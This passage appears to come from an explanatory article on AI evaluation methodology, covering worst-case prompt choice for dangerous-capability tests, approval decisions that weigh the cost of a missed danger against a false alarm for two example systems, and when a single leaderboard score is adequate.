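For dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, a high score is the bad outcome, so the least favourable specification is the prompt and settings that produce the highest score. The International Network warns that a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one, and an upper bound calculated from such a prompt would still be too low.

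A worst-case rule also depends heavily on the list of specifications, since someone who wants to block a system can keep adding harsh ones until it fails. The organisation should therefore set the list, the limit and the rule before anyone sees the scores.

### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

An organisation that can say how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm doesn't have to rely on the conventional 95%. If every error rate was equally plausible beforehand, A has about a 48% chance of exceeding the 25% limit, and B about 0.6%. Approving a system has the lower expected cost when

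(chance it is unsafe) × (cost of a missed danger) < (chance it is safe) × (cost of a false alarm)

An organisation would approve A only if it considers a missed danger less than about 1.1 times as bad as a false alarm. For B, the limit is about 170 times. An organisation that considers a missed danger 20 times as bad would therefore approve B and reject A. At 1,000 times, it would reject both and test B on more cases.

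These probabilities account only for chance variation and assume the standard marking. Few organisations could justify an exact cost ratio, but they may not need one, because any ratio between 1.1 and 170 leads to the same decisions about A and B.

### The case for a single number

People who prefer single scores point out that such scores are simple and that a buyer has to choose one system. The buyer should pick A if A and B cost the same, the loss from a wrong choice is proportional to the difference in accuracy, and nobody can collect more data. The interval from −5 to +24 wouldn't change that choice.

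Buyers can often run more cases or keep their present system for another month. They have good reason to do so before signing a long contract if one system leads by 10 points with a margin of error of 14, but not if the margin is 2. A single score doesn't show this difference. It also reflects one view of how much errors matter, which the buyer may not share.

A single score works well when it is calculated for a particular user. A company that knows its own mix of cases and the cost of its errors can combine its results into one figure. A public leaderboard has thousands of users with different needs, but it can still rank systems by one score if it prints the interval beside the score and lets readers download the case-level results to apply their own weights.
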